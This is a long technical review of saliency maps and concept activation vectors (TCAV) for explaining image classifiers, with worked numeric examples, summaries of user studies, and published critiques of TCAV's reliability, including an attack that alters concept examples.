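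The user of a saliency map can choose the class whose logit the map explains, the attribution method, the layer if the method is Grad-CAM, and the baseline if it is integrated gradients. The class matters most, since changing it can turn the "cat" map of a photograph into the "dog" map. But the user can only choose classes for which the network has an output. A network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, has an output for zebras but none for stripes. Kim and colleagues call this limitation a lack of customization.

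Vision-language models score how well a picture matches a piece of text, so a user can choose a concept and get a saliency map for it. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) compares these maps of artworks for phrases such as "convex mirror" and "Virgin Mary". Each map shows which pixels made the painting match the phrase. If the same model also guessed who painted the picture, the map for "convex mirror" wouldn't show whether the mirror affected that guess.

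### Where without what

A zebra's coat has a colour, a texture and an outline, and a bright patch on the map covers all of them at once. To see what gets lost, suppose the logit $S$ depends on the pixels only through some measurements $z_1, \dots, z_m$, one for each concept, such as the brightness or stripiness of the picture. By the chain rule, the gradient at pixel $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{c=1}^{m} \frac{\partial S}{\partial z_c}\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}$$

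The user wants $\partial S/\partial z_c$ for one concept, such as stripes. The map gives her the sum over all concepts, at each pixel.

The smallest striped picture has two pixels, one white and one black, so $x = (1, 0)$. One network responds to brightness, with $S = x_1 + x_2$, and another responds to the contrast between the pixels, with $S = x_1 - x_2$.

| For the picture (1, 0) | Brightness network | Stripe network |
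|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 1 |
| Plain gradient map (absolute values) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Logit after painting both pixels white | 2 | 0 |

All three maps are the same for both networks, even though one network ignores stripes. The signed gradients do differ, (1, 1) against (1, −1), so the calculation sometimes contains the information needed to tell the networks apart. But the usual gradient map drops the signs, and even with them, the user would have to recognise stripes in a pattern of signs across thousands of pixels in a real photograph. Painting the black pixel white immediately shows which network ignores stripes.

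Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, use ears as an example of this problem. A map doesn't show whether the network responds to the ears being pointed or round, or to their base being narrow or broad. *SketchXplain* (2026) also argues that maps lack this kind of meaning, and adds that concept-based explanations have the opposite weakness, because they aren't linked to anything visible in the picture.

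Some concepts have no particular location in an image. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) mentions a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner can affect the whole image, so even a perfectly faithful map might be bright everywhere, and a reader could not tell from it that the scanner mattered.

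Saliency maps have even more trouble with concepts that matter because they are absent. A network might recognise a horse partly because it has no stripes. Suppose the "horse" logit is $S = 1 - (x_1 - x_2)^2$, which is highest when the two pixels match. A plain grey coat, $x = (0.5, 0.5)$, gives a logit of 1, and painting a stripe, $(1, 0)$, lowers it to 0, so the high logit depends on the absence of stripes. Yet the gradient at the grey coat is $(0, 0)$. Integrated gradients also gives $(0, 0)$ from a black or a white baseline, because the two pixels stay equal along the whole path.

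Masking one pixel with black creates an edge, and the logit falls to 0.75, so each pixel gets a score of 0.25. The map highlights the whole coat, but a user could just as well conclude that the network responds to grey.

### Contrasting two classes, or adding up a region

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, point out that people rarely want to know only "why husky?". They often want to know why the network chose husky and not shih-tzu, or why it saw a dog at all. Fur texture might explain the choice of husky over shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the network saw a dog and not a cat. Someone who doesn't know which question a map addresses can easily misread it.

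The simplest contrastive map explains the difference between two logits, $S_A - S_B$, instead of $S_A$ alone, so evidence that supports both classes equally cancels out. If the classes are "zebra" and "horse", the legs should mostly disappear from the map and the coat should remain. Since the coats of zebras and horses differ mainly in their stripes, the user can reasonably guess that stripes mattered.

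This is an improvement, and sometimes it is enough. But the guess relies on what the user knows about horses and zebras, whose coats also differ in colour. The concept also has to be the main difference between two classes that the network can output. For example, no two ImageNet classes differ only in whether there is snow on the ground. Group-level maps, which answer questions such as "why dog?", come closer to letting the user pick a concept, but only if the concept is a set of existing classes.

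Elisha and colleagues tested contrastive maps with a version of the deletion test that blacks out pixels and tracks the gap between the two classes' probabilities. For a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, iterated integrated attributions scored 25.07, Grad-CAM 22.64 and integrated gradients 13.48. Some of the team had developed the first method earlier. So some maps are better than others at locating the pixels that separate two classes. The score can't show whether colour or texture separated them, because blacking out a patch removes both.

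A user could also outline a region, such as the ears, and add up the scores inside it. With integrated gradients and a black baseline, the sum is the ears' share of the change in the logit between the black picture and the actual one. This is close to what Kim and colleagues asked about cats, but it still measures the contribution of a place rather than a concept. In the two-pixel example, the region's sum is 1 for both the brightness network and the stripe network, so it doesn't show which of the two concepts a network uses.

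Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) tested region sums with doctors in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*. Their network classified photographs of faces as showing one of five genetic syndromes or as "unaffected". Because the software aligned the faces, it could automatically add up the relevance around the eyes, nose and mouth. In the study, 31 medical geneticists diagnosed 18 faces, first alone and then with the network's predictions. For 13 of them, the second round also included a saliency map and the region sums.

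The explanations didn't lead to significantly better diagnoses. On a scale where 1 means correcting a wrong answer and −1 means abandoning a right one, the average change was 0.031 with explanations and 0.056 with predictions alone. On a usefulness scale from −2 to 2, the doctors gave the maps −0.44 and the region sums −0.55. The two ratings were strongly correlated (0.93), so the doctors apparently saw little difference between the two kinds of explanation. When the network was wrong, the doctors' confidence fell by 0.154 points with explanations and 0.056 without. This larger drop might be useful, but the groups were too small to be sure.

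In one case, the map for a child with Noonan syndrome highlighted the eyes, and an expert in the team took this as emphasising their downward slant, a classic sign of the syndrome. The expert supplied the slant herself, since a bright eye region would have fitted any other property of the eyes. Sümer and colleagues note that they scored three regions, while their earlier work had linked 50 facial features to these conditions, and they suggest naming the features instead. Researchers have also built maps conditioned on a concept, such as those in *ConEx* (2026), but these need some representation of the concept first.

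### The caption experiment

Kim and colleagues also asked whether people can read the importance of a concept from ordinary saliency maps. They needed networks whose behavior they knew, at least roughly, so they trained four on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image. Each network had a different noise level $p$, the chance that a random word, such as "rabbit", replaced the correct caption. At $p = 0$ every picture of a cab contains the word "cab", and at $p = 1$ the captions don't reliably indicate the class.

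Each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, Kim and colleagues tested the networks on photographs without captions and took high accuracy to mean that the network used the picture. For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption at every noise level. For cucumbers, their relative reliance on the two varied, and accuracy without captions rose with the noise. Scores from TCAV, the researchers' own method, closely matched these results.

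They then recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed each worker maps from either the network with 0% noise or the one with 100% noise. The maps came from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Each worker did six tasks, one for every combination of class and method. In each task, the worker looked at four pictures with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on 10-point scales, and rated their own confidence on a 5-point scale.

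The workers identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between the two concepts or rated the wrong one higher. For the cab network with 0% noise, they thought the caption mattered more than the picture, when the opposite was true. They were about as likely to be highly confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one of the two methods conveyed the right answer, the other didn't, so a user who picked the wrong method would have had no warning.

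Fifty workers did six tasks each, giving 300 judgements. Even if these were independent, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 46% and 58%. That range rules out maps being a good guide in this setting, but they could still be slightly helpful.

The ground truth is also only approximate. If a network accurately recognises cabs in pictures without captions, the picture is sufficient, but the network may still rely more on the caption when there is one.

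A larger limitation is that the experiment doesn't really test the argument about where and what. The caption and the cab occupy different pixels, so a saliency map could in principle show which mattered more. The workers may have struggled to compare a small bright area with a large dim one. If a caption covers 500 pixels with a score of 1 each and the cab covers 10,000 pixels with a score of 0.1 each, the caption looks far more important, but its total is 500 and the cab's is 1,000. Adding up the scores in each region would have been easy, but Kim and colleagues didn't report trying it, so we don't know whether the maps lacked the information or the workers couldn't see it.

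The researchers also had an interest in the outcome, since they were proposing TCAV as a rival to saliency maps. They didn't show TCAV scores to the workers, so they were comparing numbers computed by TCAV with people's impressions of saliency maps.

### Spurious features that nobody suspects

Kim also worked on the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, which did show TCAV to people and had less favorable results. The researchers examined whether explanations help people discover a spurious feature they don't already know about. This matters for TCAV because users can only choose concepts they have thought of.

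Adebayo and colleagues deliberately introduced flaws into models trained on X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They did this by adding one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They measured how often adding the signal to a clean image of another class switched the prediction to that signal's class. They classed a model as flawed if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

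They compared maps using structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look. Unrelated images score near 0, and as a rule of thumb they counted 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity. Compared with an ideal map that marks only the tag, the flawed model's maps for hand X-rays with the tag scored 0.65 for the plain gradient, 0.66 for SmoothGrad and 0.67 for integrated gradients. So someone who already suspected the tag could have confirmed it this way.

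But the normal model's maps also resembled the ideal map, with scores of 0.56, 0.53 and 0.46, even though this model didn't use the tag. In the dog photographs, the plain gradient marked the tag better for the normal model (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). A bright tag on a map is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues got stronger evidence for the horse pictures by removing the tag and checking the prediction.

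A user who has only images without the tag could detect the flaw from the maps only if the flawed model's maps looked suspicious on those images. For clean hand X-rays, the flawed and normal models' maps had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for the same three methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown signal. The numbers alone are ambiguous, because a low similarity means that the maps did differ. But a user usually has only one model, with no normal version to compare it with, and she couldn't tell from a difference between two maps that she should look for a hospital tag.

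The saliency methods and TCAV struggled to detect the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to test for it. For saliency maps, this follows from the argument about location. A map could at best highlight the background, and a user would probably conclude that the model recognises dogs by the grass behind them rather than by the blur.

In the user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model. Adebayo and colleagues told only some participants about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings.

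| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Flawed model, not told | Normal model, told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the participants who used TCAV and knew about the signals rejected the flawed model. SmoothGrad users rated the flawed model one point lower than the normal one, whether or not they knew about the signals, but their ratings didn't fall below the neutral midpoint. The maps may therefore have made them somewhat more careful. TCAV's advantage also depends on somebody already suspecting the spurious signal and listing it among the concepts to test.

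### Do maps help people predict a model?

Some AI safety researchers argue more bluntly that nobody has shown saliency maps to be better than ordinary testing. They say a person could learn anything a map reveals about how a model treats individual inputs by looking through test examples and noting which features go with which outputs. They grant one exception, from 2022, when Ziegler and colleagues used scores on individual words to help people find inputs that fooled a language classifier. That took a lot of human effort and only explored inputs similar to existing examples.

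Colin and colleagues had already run a comparison close to the right one. They recruited 1,150 people online and tested whether they could learn to predict a classifier's output. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. Some saw a saliency map with each image they studied, while others saw only the images and predictions, as they would when inspecting examples. A control group saw maps of visually striking areas that were unrelated to the classifier. Nobody had maps during the test, so a map couldn't give the answer away.

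They did this for three pairs of classes. The first was huskies and wolves, with a classifier biased towards using the background. The second was two plant families whose leaves are hard to tell apart by shape. The third was kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, where the classifier was wrong on half the images. The table shows how often participants correctly predicted the classifier's output in the last session.

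| Training material | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and predictions only | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| With control map | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| With plain gradient map | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| With SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| With Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

So the blunt criticism is too strong. With huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 percentage points compared with looking at the same examples without maps. Across the sessions, occlusion (a masking method) and SmoothGrad also improved accuracy significantly. On the leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave significant improvements. For the foxes, none of the six methods helped significantly.

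Colin and colleagues used the deletion test to check whether the fox maps failed because they were unfaithful, and found no pattern that explained the failure. If anything, the more faithful methods were slightly less useful to people. The complexity of the maps didn't explain the failure either.

One study found a strong correlation between how useful saliency maps are to viewers and how visually similar the highlighted regions of the two classes are. When a classifier uses the background to tell huskies from wolves, a viewer only needs to know where it looks. But when a map highlights the ears of two kinds of fox, it doesn't show what about the ears matters.

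This is probably the best experimental support for the argument that a map shows which region a classifier used but not what it used there, but it rests on three pairs of classes that differ in other ways too. The fox images were chosen because the classifier misclassified them, and its mistakes may follow no rule that people could learn from 15 examples. A cleaner test would use the same images and vary only whether the classifier relied on colour or shape in the same region.

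Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared saliency maps with training images as aids for judging a classifier's output. They asked 320 lay users to accept or reject the classifier's labels for real and adversarial photographs. All users saw the classifier's confidence score, and most groups also received another aid, such as the three training images of the predicted class that the network represented most similarly to the input.

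On ImageNet, users were right 76.08% of the time with the three similar images, 72.58% with Grad-CAM and 72.44% with the confidence score alone. They were right 72.06% of the time with a heatmap from software that marks eye-catching objects without using the classifier. On a harder set of dog breeds, users did best with the confidence score alone, at 61.71%, compared with 60.56% with Grad-CAM and 57.20% with similar images.

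These averages give equal weight to easy and hard cases. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the real ImageNet photographs to match their natural frequency, people with a confidence score reached 84.79% and the best heatmap group reached 88.77%. So heatmaps can help with everyday objects. But their list of heatmaps includes the one that ignored the classifier, which suggests some of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the object.

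Replacing maps with concept-based explanations may not help users. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which 240 people tried to identify which attributes of synthetic images a model had been biased towards. They did better by comparing inputs with the model's predictions than by using concept-based explanations. This shows that examples are hard for any explanation to beat, although, judging by its summary of results, the study didn't use TCAV scores for concepts the user had chosen.

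### User studies since 2025

Researchers have continued to test maps on people, though often with easier questions. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) showed 43 participants the highlighted part of a picture, asked what the object was, and then asked them to choose the clearest of four heatmaps. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) asked 200 people to use maps made from a text prompt to identify which object in the picture the prompt referred to. A map can pass both tests by covering a recognisable object, even if the user learns nothing about which of the object's properties the model used.

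*VisionLogic* (2025) used a harder task, similar to the one Colin and colleagues used. Participants studied explanations of a model's decisions, then had to predict its output from the images alone. The explanations in *LLEXICORP* (2025) name a concept and highlight areas of the image meant to show it, but only 61% of responses agreed that those areas showed where the concept was. Adding a name can therefore create the new problem of showing where the named concept is.

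*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision how far they agreed that a gradient map gave enough information to understand the model's decision, and that it made them trust the classification. Ratings like these measure satisfaction. In the caption experiment, workers who picked the wrong concept were about as likely to feel very confident as those who picked the right one.

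## Testing a network for concepts the user chooses

Kim and colleagues designed testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) to answer questions about a concept such as "striped". The method assumes that stripes correspond to a direction in the activations of some layer. It uses example pictures to find this direction, then checks whether moving the activations along it raises the logit for "zebra".

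### How TCAV works

The user first collects pictures that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a second set of random pictures. The concept doesn't have to be one of the network's classes or appear in its training data. The user runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer $l$. In a convolutional layer these form a stack of grids, which the user flattens into a list of numbers.

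Next, a linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations with a hyperplane, the many-dimensional version of a straight line. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector of length 1 at right angles to this hyperplane, pointing towards the concept examples.

Suppose the layer has only two neurons. The striped pictures have average activations of (4, 5) and the random pictures (1, 1), and both groups spread equally in all directions around their averages. The best boundary is then perpendicular to the line joining the averages. The difference between the averages is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the CAV $v = (0.6, 0.8)$.

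Write $f_l(x)$ for the activations of picture $x$ at layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the logit for class $k$. The sensitivity of the logit to concept $C$ is a directional derivative:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

This number still covers only one picture. To cover a class, Kim and colleagues compute it for all $n$ pictures $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with label $k$ and take the share that is positive:

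$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of pictures } x_i \text{ with } S_{C,k,l}(x_i) > 0}{n}$$

The table does this for four pictures of zebras, using the CAV (0.6, 0.8).

| Picture | Gradient of the "zebra" logit | Derivative along the CAV | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 | yes |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 | no |
| 3 | (3, 1) | 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 | yes |
| 4 | (0.5, 0) | 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 | yes |

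Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. A score near 1 means the concept nearly always raises the logit, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

The last step is a significance test, because any set of pictures produces a CAV, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, and discard CAVs that fail. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs made from random pictures alone.

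A concept can pass this test without being important. If 500 scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the t-statistic is $0.02 / (0.1/\sqrt{500}) \approx 4.5$, which is highly significant, although the concept raises the logit in barely more than half of the pictures. The test also uses the same concept examples in every run, so it can't detect badly chosen ones.

Users can also compare two concepts directly by training the classifier to separate, say, striped pictures from dotted ones. Many of the paper's results use these relative CAVs.

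### Results on zebras, captions and eye disease

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used image classifiers. For zebras, they compared stripes, dots and zigzags. Dots scored high in one layer of GoogLeNet, but the CAVs there failed the significance test. Among the CAVs that passed, stripes were always the most important. The colour red mattered for fire engines, and the concept "female" was highly relevant to aprons. For dumbbells, 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough to show that arms mattered more than the other concepts tested.

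These results are plausible, but nobody knows exactly how GoogLeNet recognises zebras, so their plausibility is weak evidence that TCAV is right. Similarly, looking sensible is weak evidence that a heatmap is faithful.

The networks trained on captioned photographs are a better test because the researchers knew roughly what each network relied on. They made one CAV from pictures of the class and another from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels. The score for the picture CAV was high for cabs at every noise level and rose with the noise for cucumbers. These results were consistent with the networks' accuracy on photographs without captions. This is good evidence that TCAV can work, though it comes from four networks and two classes.

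The third application was to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The levels run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe). For level 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors look for and a low score to an irrelevant one. For level 1, it also gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2. The network often mistook level 1 for level 2, so the score may help explain these mistakes. A doctor who advised the researchers said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight at level 1. The researchers didn't test whether this would correct the grades.

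### What a count of signs leaves out

In the worked example, the score would still be 0.75 if the third derivative were 0.001 instead of 2.6. Kim and colleagues point out that their score uses only the sign of each derivative and that a different measure could include the size.

*Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2021) does this by averaging the derivatives. In the example the average is 0.775, but 84% of the total comes from the third picture. The count shows how common an effect is, while the average also depends on how large it is. Lundberg and colleagues criticized averaged SHAP values for the same reason, and their solution would work here too, since a plot of all four derivatives shows both how common the effect is and how large.

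A concept can also matter in every picture and still get a neutral score. If the output is again the product $x_1 x_2$, the class consists of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the CAV for the first feature is (1, 0), the derivatives along the CAV are 1 and −1. The TCAV score is then 0.5 and the average derivative is 0, even though flipping the feature's sign would change the output for both inputs. TCAV covers a whole class, but positive and negative effects can cancel, as they do when someone averages saliency maps.

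Derivatives of exactly zero cause another problem, because the score counts them as not positive. Suppose the "zebra" logit rises with the amount of stripes up to some point and then stays flat. If every image in the class is past that point, all the derivatives are zero and so is the score. A user would normally conclude from this that stripes count against "zebra".

*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) shifts the activations a finite distance along the CAV and records how the prediction changes, instead of taking the derivative. In the example with the flat stretch, a large enough backward shift would reduce the stripes and lower the logit, showing that the network depends on stripes.

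### Choosing the examples

The score also depends on which pictures the user collects. Suppose that, in the two-neuron example, the first neuron responds to grass and the second to stripes. The striped pictures mostly show animals outdoors, so on average they activate both neurons strongly, while the random pictures activate both weakly. The CAV (0.6, 0.8) therefore represents a mixture of grass and stripes.

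If the user replaces the random pictures with pictures of unstriped animals on grass, which have average activations of (4, 1), the difference from the striped pictures is (0, 4) and the CAV becomes (0, 1). The four derivatives are now −1, −1, 1 and 0, and the score falls from 0.75 to 0.25, even though the network, the zebras and the striped pictures haven't changed. The original score was high mainly because the network responds to grass.

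Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, argue that earlier work largely overlooked this dependence on the "rather arbitrary" non-concept examples. To illustrate the worst case, they altered a CAV in a ResNet-18 network to push the derivatives for three classes in directions of their choice, which shifted the TCAV scores. This test doesn't measure how much a score would change between two honest choices of examples.

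The choice of contrast images mattered when Nicolson and colleagues tested a network that detects melanoma. With random images, the linear classifiers for medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate, and guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 60–75% with images that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. For simple distractions such as rulers and dark corners, accuracy was 80–90%. The CAVs were therefore less reliable for the medical concepts, which matter most to a doctor, than for the distractions.

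The concept examples matter as much as the contrast. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) made CAVs for the same 32 concepts from two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, in the same scene-recognition network. They compared the two CAVs for each concept using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity was below 0.1, with 0.267 for "ceiling" and a slightly negative value for "rock".

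On average, the classifiers separated the concepts well on both collections, so they weren't the problem. Many directions can separate the same two groups of pictures, and the best one depends on what else differs between them. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images.

These figures concern the vectors, and two quite different CAVs could still produce similar TCAV scores. But other concept-based explanations also changed in meaning with the dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues used a simpler method that predicts the network's output from the concepts in a picture. They explained the class "hockey arena" with "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" when using ADE20k, and with "plaything" and "road" when using Pascal. They recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data.

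### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network first recognises the toilet and the shower and then concludes that the room is a bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this is unlikely if toilets are harder to recognise than bathrooms. They compared concepts with classes using average precision, adjusted for how common each label is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, a standard collection, and 37.5% for the scene classes they are used to explain. In a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

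The gap is large, but the comparison favours the classes, because the class results came from networks trained to recognise those classes, while each concept got only a linear classifier on features learned for another task. Using features from a network trained on scenes made no significant difference, which strengthens the result, but a linear classifier is still a limited test of what a network can recognise. A network could also use part of a concept, such as the white curve of a toilet bowl, without reliably identifying toilets. The result is a good reason to check a CAV's accuracy before using it, but weaker evidence that the explanations are wrong.

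### Entangled concepts

The grass in the striped pictures is an example of entanglement, where a CAV represents a second concept along with its labelled one. Nicolson and colleagues studied entanglement with Elements, a set of artificial images containing shapes of chosen colours and textures. In one version, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally likely, while in another, every red shape was a triangle.

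They trained a network on each version and tested the class "striped triangles", for which colour is irrelevant. Only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers in the first network, but "red" did too in the second. Yet the second network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it is unlikely to have relied on red. "Red" scored highly because its CAV had turned towards triangles.

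Because the score ignores the size of each derivative, even slight entanglement can make it badly wrong. Suppose a network responds to grass but not to stripes, with a gradient of (1, 0) for every picture. A nearly perfect CAV for stripes, such as (0.01, 0.99995), gives a derivative of 0.01 each time, so the score for stripes is 1, the highest possible. If the small tilt towards grass is the same in every run, the scores will be consistent and the significance test won't detect the error.

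*ICON decomposition* (2026) lists instability and this absorption of correlated concepts as the two main problems with CAV-based scores. Nicolson and colleagues suggest computing the cosine similarity between the CAVs of related concepts. In the network trained on red triangles, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" would be similar. The check only covers concepts the user includes, so someone who hadn't thought of grass would learn nothing about it.

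Contrasting concepts can also be entangled. Each object in Elements has only one colour, and the network represented red, blue and green by partly opposite directions. Moving along the CAV for red therefore means moving away from blue and green.

### Different layers, different answers

A user also has to pick a layer. In Kim and colleagues' networks, the linear classifiers could detect colours at every layer but detected objects better in later ones. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* states that the best layer depends on the concept and the network.

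Nicolson and colleagues asked whether CAVs from two layers can mean the same thing. They call two CAVs consistent if adding the first to the earlier layer's activations has exactly the same effect as adding the second to the later layer's. They prove this is possible only if the part of the network between the two layers computes a linear function plus a periodic function whose period is the first CAV. A trained network is very unlikely to have this form.

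The scores can also differ between layers in practice. In one Elements network, "cross" raised the logit for "solid red squares" at one layer and lowered it at the next, although the classifiers for shapes were over 93% accurate at every layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes raised the logits for "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer, but the scores at earlier layers suggested that the network was insensitive to stripes.

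To measure how often layers disagree, Nicolson and colleagues gave each pair of concept and class a consistency score, which is 1 if all layers agree on whether the concept raises or lowers the logit and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for ImageNet. The score was 0.5 or less in 23% of the Elements cases and 14% of the ImageNet ones, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. Most conclusions therefore don't depend on the layer, but a result from a single layer still needs checking.

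CAVs can also depend on position. If all the example pictures have stripes on the left, the CAV represents stripes on the left. This can be an advantage. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise "striped triangles on the left" and tested it with separate CAVs for stripes on each side. The CAV for the left got a high score, while the score for the right was often no different from random. A user can detect an unwanted dependence by rearranging the CAV's entries into the layer's grid and checking whether some cells have much larger values than others.

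### Noise, and recent attempts to reduce it

The TCAV score varies with the random pictures drawn, even when the examples, the contrast and the layer are fixed. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures. Their experiments on images, tables, text and multimodal models were consistent with this. But the variance of the TCAV score stayed about the same in most settings however many pictures they used, although they had expected it to fall too. They warn that a user might get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

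They attribute the problem to pictures whose derivative is close to zero. In the worked example, turning the CAV by 16 degrees, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), changes the derivative of the second picture from −0.2 to 0.2 and the score from 0.75 to 1. Using more random pictures makes such turns smaller, but a derivative of almost exactly zero will still change sign.

Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend splitting the random pictures into several smaller sets, computing a score from each, and averaging the scores. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of sets.

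Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, disagree with this advice. They prefer to use all the pictures for one accurate CAV and to replace each yes-or-no vote with a gradual one:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{S(x)}{\tau(x)}\right)$$

Here $\tau(x)$ is the standard deviation that noise in the CAV produces in the derivative, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero. For simplicity, let $\tau$ be 0.4 for all four zebras. Their votes are then 0.84, 0.31, 1.00 and 0.77, for an average of 0.73. The turn of 16 degrees raises this new score by 0.15, to 0.88, compared with a rise of 0.25 in the original score.

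In their model of the noise, a vote equals the probability that the concept truly raises the logit for that picture. A second setting gives the same average as repeated runs, and they calculate that its variance is about a third lower. But the new score still doesn't measure importance, because $\tau$ shrinks as the user adds examples, and a tiny derivative again counts as almost a full vote.

Other researchers compute the CAV differently. *ConEx* skips the classifier and subtracts the average activation of the other examples from that of the concept examples, as the worked example did. It cites earlier evidence that this is more robust to perturbations. Wenkmann and Garreau report that the method is about 46 times faster than logistic regression, and they recommend it to anyone who needs a stable vector. FastCAV, a method from 2025, subtracts the average of all the examples instead. Schnoor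 and colleagues showed in 2025 that this vector has the same direction but a different length, so the TCAV score must be identical.

Two further methods, concept activation regions and Concept Gradient, are for concepts that no flat boundary can separate from other inputs. All these changes can improve the estimate, but they use the user's examples as they are. Subtracting averages, for example, produced a CAV that was partly grass from the striped pictures.

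### Tampering with the concept examples

Kim and colleagues suggested that TCAV might help detect adversarial attacks. They altered a noise image and an ordinary photograph until the network classified both as zebras, and found that the pattern of TCAV scores still differed from that for real zebra photographs. As in Selvaraju and colleagues' test of Grad-CAM, the alterations were designed to change the prediction, not the explanation.

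Brown and Kvinge attacked the explanation. They left the network and the zebra photographs alone and altered the pictures that define the concept. The attack works as follows. The attacker picks a layer and calculates $\mu$, the average activations of some unrelated pictures. For each concept example $x_i$, the attacker then looks for the small change $\delta_i$ that brings its activations closest to that average:

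$$\delta_i = \underset{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}{\arg\min}\; \lVert f_l(x_i + \delta) - \mu \rVert$$

Brown and Kvinge set $\epsilon$ to 8/255, so no pixel value changed by more than about 3% of its range. A person still sees stripes in the altered pictures, but the network represents them more like the unrelated pictures, and the CAV no longer points towards stripes. In a targeted version, $\mu$ is the average for a different concept.

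Both versions of the attack worked on InceptionV1. In the untargeted version, "scaly" became much less important for several kinds of snake. In the targeted version, altered pictures of corgis made the concept "corgi" look important for recognising honeycombs. The effect varied by class and layer. For green snakes, the score barely changed at one layer but fell sharply at another.

The attacker doesn't need access to the network under examination. Brown and Kvinge altered striped pictures using InceptionV1 and then used them to test two networks with different designs, MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer. Both had tested as sensitive to stripes at every layer shown, but neither did with the altered pictures. Repeating the test with different random pictures, as Brown and Kvinge did with 70 sets, doesn't help, because every run uses the same altered examples.

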